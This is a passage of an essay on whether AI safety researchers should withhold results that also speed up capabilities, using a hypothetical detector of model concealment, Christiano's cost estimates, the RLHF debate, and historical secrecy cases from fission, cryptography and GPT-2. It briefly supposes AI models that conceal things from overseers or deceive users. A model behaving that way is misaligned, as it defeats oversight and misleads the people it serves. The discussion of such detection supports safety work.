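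The weakest assumption is probably that the method makes progress permanently faster. Many results give a one-time improvement, like the 5% improvement that brought milestones forward by 26 days in the earlier example. Once others rediscover such a result, later milestones arrive when they would have anyway. If powerful AI is three years away, a secret that lasts 8 months on average has about a 1% chance of lasting until then, so withholding the improvement would delay powerful AI by only about 7 hours in expectation. The estimate can also be too low, since a result that attracts investors or leads to further discoveries may speed up progress by more than its direct effect.

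### What safety work loses

While the method is secret, safety teams work without the detector. To compare their loss with the delay in capabilities, the researcher needs to know how much safety progress a month of delay is worth. Christiano conservatively guesses that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. At that ratio, a delay of 2.4 days is worth 24 days of safety progress, or 10% of the 8 months of secrecy. The researcher should therefore publish if the method would make safety research more than 10% faster, and withhold it otherwise.

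Keeping the result secret for longer increases the delay and the loss to safety work in the same proportion, so r and l affect how much is at stake but not which option is better.

That changes if others would rediscover only the cheaper training and never notice that the method detects concealment, as in the earlier table. Rediscovery would then end the delay but leave the safety teams without the detector, so a high r is a strong reason to publish. She should therefore estimate separately how soon others would find each half of the method.

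### Christiano's estimate for safety research as a whole

The exchange rate comes from a 2023 comment in which Christiano replied to Conjecture's post about not accelerating problems one is trying to solve. Conjecture had argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should demand much stronger evidence than usual before speeding up public progress. Christiano agreed that, all else being equal, safety researchers should pick topics that accelerate capabilities as little as possible. But he didn't think this was a major consideration, and he asked people who disagreed to use numbers. His own model has three factors:

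- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a fraction of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work, and called this very conservative.
- B is how much those researchers accelerate capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of accelerating capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of accelerating safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

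The harm from side effects, as a fraction of the value of safety work, is then A × B × C. For example, suppose A = 10% and safety researchers advance safety by a month in one month of work. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have advanced capabilities by a tenth of a month. Their safety work advances capabilities by a tenth of that, or a hundredth of a month, as a side effect. Each month of acceleration is ten times as bad as a month of safety progress is good, so the harm cancels a tenth of the benefit.

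Christiano thought that people who disagreed with him mainly assumed a higher B, often around 1, and around 10 for good alignment work. The table keeps C at 10.

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A safety researcher can mostly ignore side effects at the top of the table, but at the bottom, safety research does at least as much harm as good. Christiano accepted that side effects would be worth thinking about at B = 1 and a major consideration at B = 10.

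But B = 10 means that safety researchers accelerate capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose. This could be true of an exceptional discovery, but it's hard to believe as an average for the field, since people who try to make AI more capable should usually be better at it than people who don't.

Christiano thought the true ratio was closer to 1%, partly because he attributed less than 30% of AI's acceleration to capabilities research, and the rest to things like cheaper computing power and experience with products. He also warned that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the others, which he guessed would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything.

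Some people object that the safety work in question doesn't help. Christiano replied that the real disagreement is then about whether the work is useful, because useless work would be a bad idea even without side effects. Soares objected that alignment research has to proceed step by step, while many people can work on capabilities in parallel. If so, more researchers can't make up for lost time, and C should be higher. Christiano disagreed and said that Soares had offered no real evidence for this claim.

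Some of these inputs have changed since 2023. Christiano expected C to rise as the world responded to AI, because people would then do more useful preparation in each month of delay. Governments and companies are doing much more about AI risk in 2026 than in 2023, so by his reasoning C should now be above 10. Spending on computing power has also grown enormously, which probably reduces the share of progress that comes from research ideas and lowers the ratio.

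A may change too. In a debate with Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour, Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5–50% of total AI investment, depending on how severe the risk looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. With B = 0.1 and C = 10, the ratio equals A, so side effects would matter more if Christiano is right than if Alfour is. There is no good measurement of B from either year. AI systems that help with research could also raise r by helping others find a withheld result sooner.

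### Did safety research cause the ChatGPT boom?

The best-known candidate for a high B is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward answers they would rate highly. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a first step toward more ambitious alignment methods. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, he defended this work in a post. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway once it became commercially important.

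Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was "very confused" by the claim about profits. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier model GPT-3. In his view, ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, since the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

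Christiano answered that two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, differed only modestly. He gave more weight to other explanations for ChatGPT's success: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, anyone could easily try it, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

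Soon afterwards Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for its hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka granted that this was plausible but offered to bet against it. The episode suggests that comparing models on ordinary tasks can miss what matters commercially. RLHF may improve good answers only a little but prevent many of the terrible ones that a company worries about when deciding whether to release a chatbot.

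Christiano also objected to the $10 billion for a more general reason. Many other things influenced AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If we credit each with a huge effect, the total is far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

Habryka tried to answer this objection with numbers. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, guessed that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which he found reasonable for the biggest AI product in years. Another commenter thought his total was too high, reasoning that if four big companies invested $50 billion each, at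 $900,000 per worker for salary and equipment, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI.

Christiano then pointed out a correction that favored Habryka. When causes are independent, their variances add, and variance is the square of the typical variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each have a $10 billion effect, because 100 × 10² = 100². Adding the effects directly would allow only ten such causes. The limit is looser still for causes that depend on one another. If ChatGPT needed both OpenAI and Microsoft's money, removing either would have removed the whole effect, so the whole effect can be attributed to each.

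Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as 2–5% of such a large total. He estimated that a 2–5% increase in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought powerful AI would have come 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks.

Their estimates differ for several reasons. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly toward human-level AI than most AI investment, and so sped up its arrival three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he expected extra investment in one year to lead to more in later years. He generally puts more weight on particular events than Christiano, who focuses more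 on underlying trends.

GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI anyway, then ChatGPT drew it 15 weeks early and can't have brought powerful AI forward by more than that. The effect would be much smaller, because AI was already progressing before the attention came. For example, if the attention made later progress 25% faster, getting it 15 weeks early would save 3 weeks. So Christiano's range seems more likely for the release itself, unless ChatGPT caused a kind of race that GPT-4 wouldn't have.

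This argument is weaker for RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF for GPT-4. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano credited it with much less.

In a similar dispute about Anthropic, one person guessed that the company's existence had sped up AI by 3–5 months, mostly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. Another replied that releasing a product months earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months.

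Christiano thinks the stronger case against safety researchers is that some of them helped train large language models in the first place. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, later said that the safety team Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI worked on scaling up such models, partly because its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Amodei agreed with this account. If that work sped up the field as much as people suspect, it is a better example of a high B than RLHF.

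RLHF's benefits are uncertain too. Christiano wanted to develop it early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most of that follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3, and it needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He admits that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. That would have delayed AI somewhat with little harm to safety, which is the best argument for having held RLHF back.

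### Ideas that others will find anyway

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes turns this kind of waiting into a rule for ideas that might be important for building advanced AI. If such an idea is wrong, publishing it achieves little. If it's right, the people building advanced AI will have to discover it, so someone will eventually publish it, and whoever withheld it can then talk freely about the safety research that depends on it. Until then, they can keep thinking about it in private. Byrnes calls withholding a clear win in such cases.

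Other people use the same premise, that someone else will find the idea anyway, to argue that publishing does little harm. Both arguments are partly right, since a high r shrinks both the delay from withholding and the loss to safety work. But a high r only makes harmful work less harmful, not useful. Whether that excuses the person who does the work is an ethical question about what happens when many people decide separately.

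Byrnes's rule is most convincing when the safety research can wait. Suppose an idea is necessary for advanced AI, but others find it only a year before someone builds the system. Safety researchers then get one year to work with it in public, instead of the six they would have had if its discoverer had published it five years earlier. The discoverer can make up some of that lost time by working on it privately, but one person makes slower progress than a field.

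The rule also doesn't cover the detector, because a company can build advanced AI without finding a way to detect concealment. The researcher can count on others to discover cheaper training, but not the detector, which is what makes her method valuable for safety. If she can separate the two, the rule supports publishing the detector and withholding the training method.

Byrnes applies the rule selectively, publishing some ideas and withholding others. He finds these decisions "super annoying and stressful" and says he never knows whether he got them right. He made these remarks in a comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, the essay critical of individual withdrawal. The essay's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines altogether. Byrnes objected that some projects greatly speed up AI for hardly any safety benefit, and that nobody can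 recognize them without considering timelines.

The essay's better point is that people making these estimates tend to doubt an indirect benefit, such as worried capabilities researchers making the risk more credible, but believe an equally indirect harm, such as a paper speeding up AI. Anyone who counts the harm should apply the same standard to the benefit.

### When solving a problem speeds up deployment

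The harm considered so far comes from people using a result to build more capable AI, but a pure safety result could also do harm if it persuades them to deploy a system sooner. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow deployment while it remains unsolved. Leaders may deploy a system without noticing its illegible problems. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

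His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of problems he has tried to make more legible. One is that AI systems may coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated. Another is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy to help with safety research and avoid catastrophic philosophical errors.

Dai's argument depends on whether leaders really would wait. Suppose there is a probability q that they would delay deployment until some legible problem is solved. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that solving it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if they wouldn't wait, but raises it by 2 points if they would, because it then only brings deployment forward. On average, solving the problem lowers the risk by 5(1 − q) − 2q = 5 − 7q points. This is positive when q is below about 0.71, so with these numbers Dai's argument holds only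 if leaders are quite likely to wait.

Several commenters on *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that companies would hold back a system because of a safety problem they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. These are good reasons to doubt that q is close to 1, but it isn't 0 either, because companies do sometimes delay a release over a visible safety problem. It probably also differs a lot between problems, since a company has more reason to wait for a fix if the problem would embarrass it in front of customers.

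Another commenter distrusted any argument against doing something good because others will respond badly, and gave the standard reply that "good things are good". Dai answered that capabilities researchers could say the same, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai replied that even a dangerous system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. He's right that both arguments involve other people's choices, but an argument that depends on three people each reacting in a particular way is usually less likely to hold than one that depends on a single reaction.

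Dai expects Christiano to object that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem first to gain the skills they need for less legible ones. Another objection is that legibility comes in degrees, and working on a partly legible problem may be a good way to get leaders to understand it. Neither objection defeats the argument in every case, but both make it harder to apply to a particular project.

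Dai's argument gives the researcher a reason to hesitate even about publishing the detector. If her company would refuse to release a model until it could check for concealment, publishing the detector might lead it to release the model. The detector is a clear gain if the company would release the model anyway. She may be able to find out what the company would do by asking her colleagues, so q is easier to estimate than r.

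Some advocates of regulation argue that only cautious companies adopt new safety tests voluntarily, which slows them down and gives reckless competitors the lead. One of them concedes that the argument's weakest premise is that caution slows a company down. He recommends lobbying for rules that bind everyone rather than withholding safety research.

### The doomed climber

An even more radical argument implies that safety measures can be dangerous because they work. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is 4 feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

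They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

The argument concludes that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present it as a puzzle and challenge readers who find the conclusion repugnant to identify the false premise. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

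Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows and so prevent the failure altogether, because every safety mechanism relies on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction doesn't. They also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so that danger gets ahead at some point, with worse results the later this happens.

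Suppose, for illustration, that the damage from a failure doubles every year, and that a safety measure postpones the first failure from year 2 to year 5. The failure is then 8 times as bad, so the measure is worth having only if it also gives at least a 7 in 8 chance that no failure ever happens. That standard is demanding, and it becomes more so as the damage grows.

But these numbers cover only the first failure. The climber stops climbing when she falls, while AI companies would probably repair the damage and carry on. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the town is now hit first, but reduces the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that one should save the village, but reply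 that AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way the later attacks are, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

That reply makes the argument depend on how people react to accidents. A safety measure that prevents a small disaster could be harmful if the disaster would have persuaded governments to stop AI development. But if companies would have fixed the fault and continued, the measure saves lives and may change little else. Cappelen and colleagues give no strong evidence that small disasters lead people to stop, and they reject as naive the idea that a larger first disaster would end all climbing forever.

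A commenter on the forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper noticed a different gap in the argument, which is that many of the people who fear AI most, including Yudkowsky, mainly want to halt its development. Halting development is more like telling the climber to come down than giving her chalk, and premise 3 is false for it. The argument is therefore best understood as a warning about measures that make it easier to keep building more powerful systems.

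Hoping for useful accidents also raises a moral problem, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses in a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, a related paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein. According to that paper, an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who keeps safety rules weak so that an accident will create support for a ban. The regulator seems to use the accident's victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator who kept the rules weak only to promote economic growth wouldn't be using the victims that way. That regulator would, however, be relying on luck to produce an accident bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to end humanity.

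She also doubts that accidents give enough warning when risk builds gradually. Before a financial crisis, banks can cover each other's losses for years while the whole system becomes more fragile, so small failures don't prompt stricter rules. If AI makes economies and governments fragile in a similar way, the first accident anyone takes seriously may come too late.

Her moral objection applies to only some reasons for withholding a result. If the researcher keeps the detector secret because publishing it would also make training cheaper, she may foresee that some model will deceive its users, but her plan doesn't depend on their being harmed. Her plan does depend on harm if she keeps the detector secret so that a model will deceive people and frighten governments into acting.

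## Discoveries that were withheld, and for how long

The researcher can check her guess about how soon others would find the method against the few cases where someone withheld a result and the date of its rediscovery is known. The best documented come from nuclear physics, cryptography and AI, and the delays range from about five weeks to sixteen years.

### Nuclear fission

From 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard looked for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His record on secrecy is mixed, but people have cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced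 its risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that set out to check this story for lessons about advanced AI.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart quotes Szilard's later explanation that both men wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

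On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter, he wrote only that it might be necessary to prevent publication, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

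The physicists at Columbia had independently found the same thing and just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

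On March 31 Szilard's allies cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important results secret.

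Joliot refused in early April. He had little sympathy for secrecy, and his group expected to lose credit and funding to people who published first. They doubted that everyone would honor a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They also pointed to an American news release that seemed to show the secret was already out, but it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. On April 22 the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

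Columbia had held its papers back for about five weeks. Weart writes that the attempt at secrecy nearly succeeded but "failed disastrously". He notes that few laboratories could do the experiment and only Columbia and Joliot's group were attempting it. But the two groups found the neutrons within weeks of each other, so even if Joliot had agreed, the secret might have lasted only months.

Secrecy worked better after the war began. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that carbon could serve as the moderator in the kind of reactor they had in mind, slowing neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but eventually kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. Later that year German physicists measured the same quantity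 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen called deuterium, and never got enough of it.

Historians disagree about how much the secret mattered. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Impurities in the graphite had probably spoiled the German measurement, and Fermi's number would have exposed the error. Physicists in Britain made a similar mistake, but they could compare their result with his. But the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the problem to impurities in 1941, and the historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials chose heavy water partly because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much. In that case, Fermi's number might have saved the Germans some time without changing their choice. Either way, the researcher's model of secrecy doesn't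 cover this case, because it assumes that any answer rivals reach is correct.

Another secret from 1940 didn't last. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process without seeing its connection with fission. In July, about two months after Turner, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a similar route in a report for the German army.

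The Berkeley paper drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped lead to censorship. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to print. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists who kept quiet, because withholding a paper most harms someone who hasn't yet established a reputation.

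This censorship concealed the results, but readers could still notice that articles were missing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as an officer in the Red Army, found that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He knew the field well, having co-discovered a new form of radioactive decay two years earlier. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and urged Stalin to start building an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942.

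The Soviet authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence reports had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, so it is hard to know how much difference his letter made. Still, he had worked out the most important fact using only a library. Breit's committee let some innocuous papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap in publications.

### Public-key cryptography

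Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages normally had to share a secret key first. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ recalls that supplying the armed forces with all the keys they needed was a headache. He writes that nobody had a reason to look for an alternative, because everyone thought one was obviously impossible.

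Ellis changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. In the scheme it described, the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears the noise too but can't remove it, so the call is private even though the two speakers share no secret. In January 1970 he wrote an internal report proving that something similar was possible, in principle, with ordinary encryption.

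Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method and described it in a note dated November 20, 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and reveals only their product N. To send a number M, the sender calculates

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Recovering M requires P and Q, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find them from a large N. As an example with primes far too small for real use, let P = 5 and Q = 7, so that N = 35. The message 2 becomes 2^35 mod 35 = 18. The recipient uses the primes to work out two exponents, 5 and 3, and calculates 18^5 mod 7 = 2 and 18^3 mod 5 = 2. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, the original message.

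In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described nearly the same method, now called RSA after their initials. Cocks's version had been secret for three years and four months by then. Ellis's general idea had been secret for almost six and a half years when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed it in a conference paper in June 1976.

The third discovery at GCHQ is harder to date. Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (January 1974) described a scheme in which a message passes between the two sides three times while each side adds and then removes its own encryption. Williamson later thought of a simpler way for two people to agree on a key. They publicly choose a base x and a modulus q, and each picks a secret number, a or b. They send each other x^a and x^b (mod q), and each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret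 number. Both now have x^(ab) (mod q), which an eavesdropper can't easily calculate.

Diffie and Hellman published the same method in November 1976. Williamson's note on it is dated August 10, 1976, only three months earlier and after their first public paper. Ellis says Williamson thought of it long before he wrote it down. That may well be true, but unlike the other two dates, it relies on memory rather than documents.

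GCHQ kept its discoveries secret even after others had made them too. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ began putting the papers on the internet in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's first report, and that Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention. Ellis had died that November. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ later released two of his 1970 papers.

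GCHQ seems to have done little with its lead. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) quotes Ellis as telling Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did". In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier thinks that the British didn't see their discovery as a solution to the problem of managing keys, and that they never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The first claim is hard to square with Ellis's account, which begins with the armed forces' trouble with keys, though Ellis wrote it after the public work and hindsight may have shaped it. The claim about signatures is more plausible, since Ellis describes no work on them.

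Publication may also have sped up the research. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's practical method, while the public field took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. One comparison can't prove much, but it supports the earlier objection to Byrnes's rule, that someone working on an idea in private progresses more slowly than a field would.

### An attack that IBM kept quiet

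In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. The designers already knew of a powerful attack that outsiders later called differential cryptanalysis.

The attacker gets the target to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES combines parts of a message with parts of the secret key by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. If a and b are the two messages and k is the key, then

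(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

So the key cancels out, and the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to the next step without knowing the key. That step uses lookup tables called S-boxes, which turn some input differences into particular output differences much more often than chance would. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 8 of 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, where an even spread would give 2. By following the likeliest differences through the cipher and comparing them with the encrypted results, the attacker can eventually work out the key.

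Coppersmith, who was on the IBM team, explains how it defended DES. The designers chose S-boxes in which no input difference leads to the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. Each S-box that the difference passes through then makes the attacker's predicted pattern at least four times less likely, and the design forces the difference through many S-boxes. As a result, the best version of the attack that he discusses needs about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, which he considered infeasible.

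IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the people involved decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack and so weaken America's lead in cryptography. Outsiders found the attack gradually. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against another cipher, FEAL. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) also described the method, which could break DES in a few minutes on a personal computer when the cipher was cut from sixteen rounds to eight.

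IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis for about sixteen years when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their rediscovery of it in 1990. The company stayed silent for another two years, until IBM's Don Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir shortly before they sent their book on the attack to the publisher.

This is the closest historical match to the researcher's problem, because the same knowledge helped both attackers and defenders. IBM could use it to protect DES without telling anyone, which left designers elsewhere unable to use it to protect their own ciphers. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) applied the attack to several other ciphers, including FEAL and LOKI, and found that almost any structural change to DES made it much weaker. The secrecy had left people who relied on those other designs exposed. It also made people suspect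 that DES contained a deliberate weakness, and Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to convince them that IBM had been hiding the cipher's strengths.

### GPT-2 and hidden reasoning

AI companies have withheld their work for much shorter periods. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Citing fears of misuse, it released only a much smaller version at first, then larger ones, and the full model in November.

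By then outsiders had already replicated the model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released their own full-size version in August, six months after the announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. OpenAI had withheld the trained model but had published a paper on how it worked, so replicating it mainly took data, computing power and some skill.

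It's hard to say what the delay achieved, since no disaster followed the release of the copy or the original. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on GPT-2 in 2024. He warned that it's hard to know how severe imagined future risks will be, which is a big problem for anyone who uses them to justify present policy (quoted in Willison, 2024). That is a fair criticism of the fears about GPT-2. But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so its harmless release is weak evidence about what would happen if a company released a leading 2026 model.

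OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of that reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and kept most details of the training private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also reasons at length but shows users the full reasoning. DeepSeek published the model and a paper about its training, which used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of publications by a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

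That was only four months after o1's release, although OpenAI must have had the method for some time before then. DeepSeek may not have worked entirely independently. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1, but OpenAI suspected it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

A company that discovers a rival's method doesn't immediately have an equally useful model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a company may well keep its customers for a while after others discover its method.

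### How far open models trail

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. The gap between such models and the best closed ones roughly shows how long companies keep a capability to themselves. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap at three months, using an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026, it estimated the gap at four months, or 8 points on the index, for the period since January.

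The scores behind these averages are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. That is slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier, and below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score is about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

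The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. It acknowledges that its data are imperfect, but if it's right, the true gap in 2026 could be closer to eight months than four.

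Companies may also be publishing less, which would tend to make their methods harder to copy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategic papers about generative AI. If open models trail by four months on average, competitors may often match what a method can do before the paper appears.

The four-month open-model gap is better evidence for how long withholding preserves a company's lead than for how long the researcher's method would stay secret. A competitor can match a model's abilities without finding the withheld method, for example by buying more chips or imitating the model's answers. The gap is also measured from the model's release, when the company may already have used the method internally for months. A method can therefore stay secret for much longer than the advantage it provides, though it can also leak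 the day a product appears.

### The delays, and the secrets nobody can count

| What was held back | By whom | From | Others had it by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission | Columbia physicists | March 1939 | April 1939 | 5 weeks |
| Carbon's suitability for reactors | Fermi and Anderson | Spring 1940 | No agreed date in Germany | Disputed |
| A route to plutonium | Turner | May 1940 | July 1940 | 2 months |
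| The existence of secret fission work | American physicists | June 1940 | 1942 | About 2 years |
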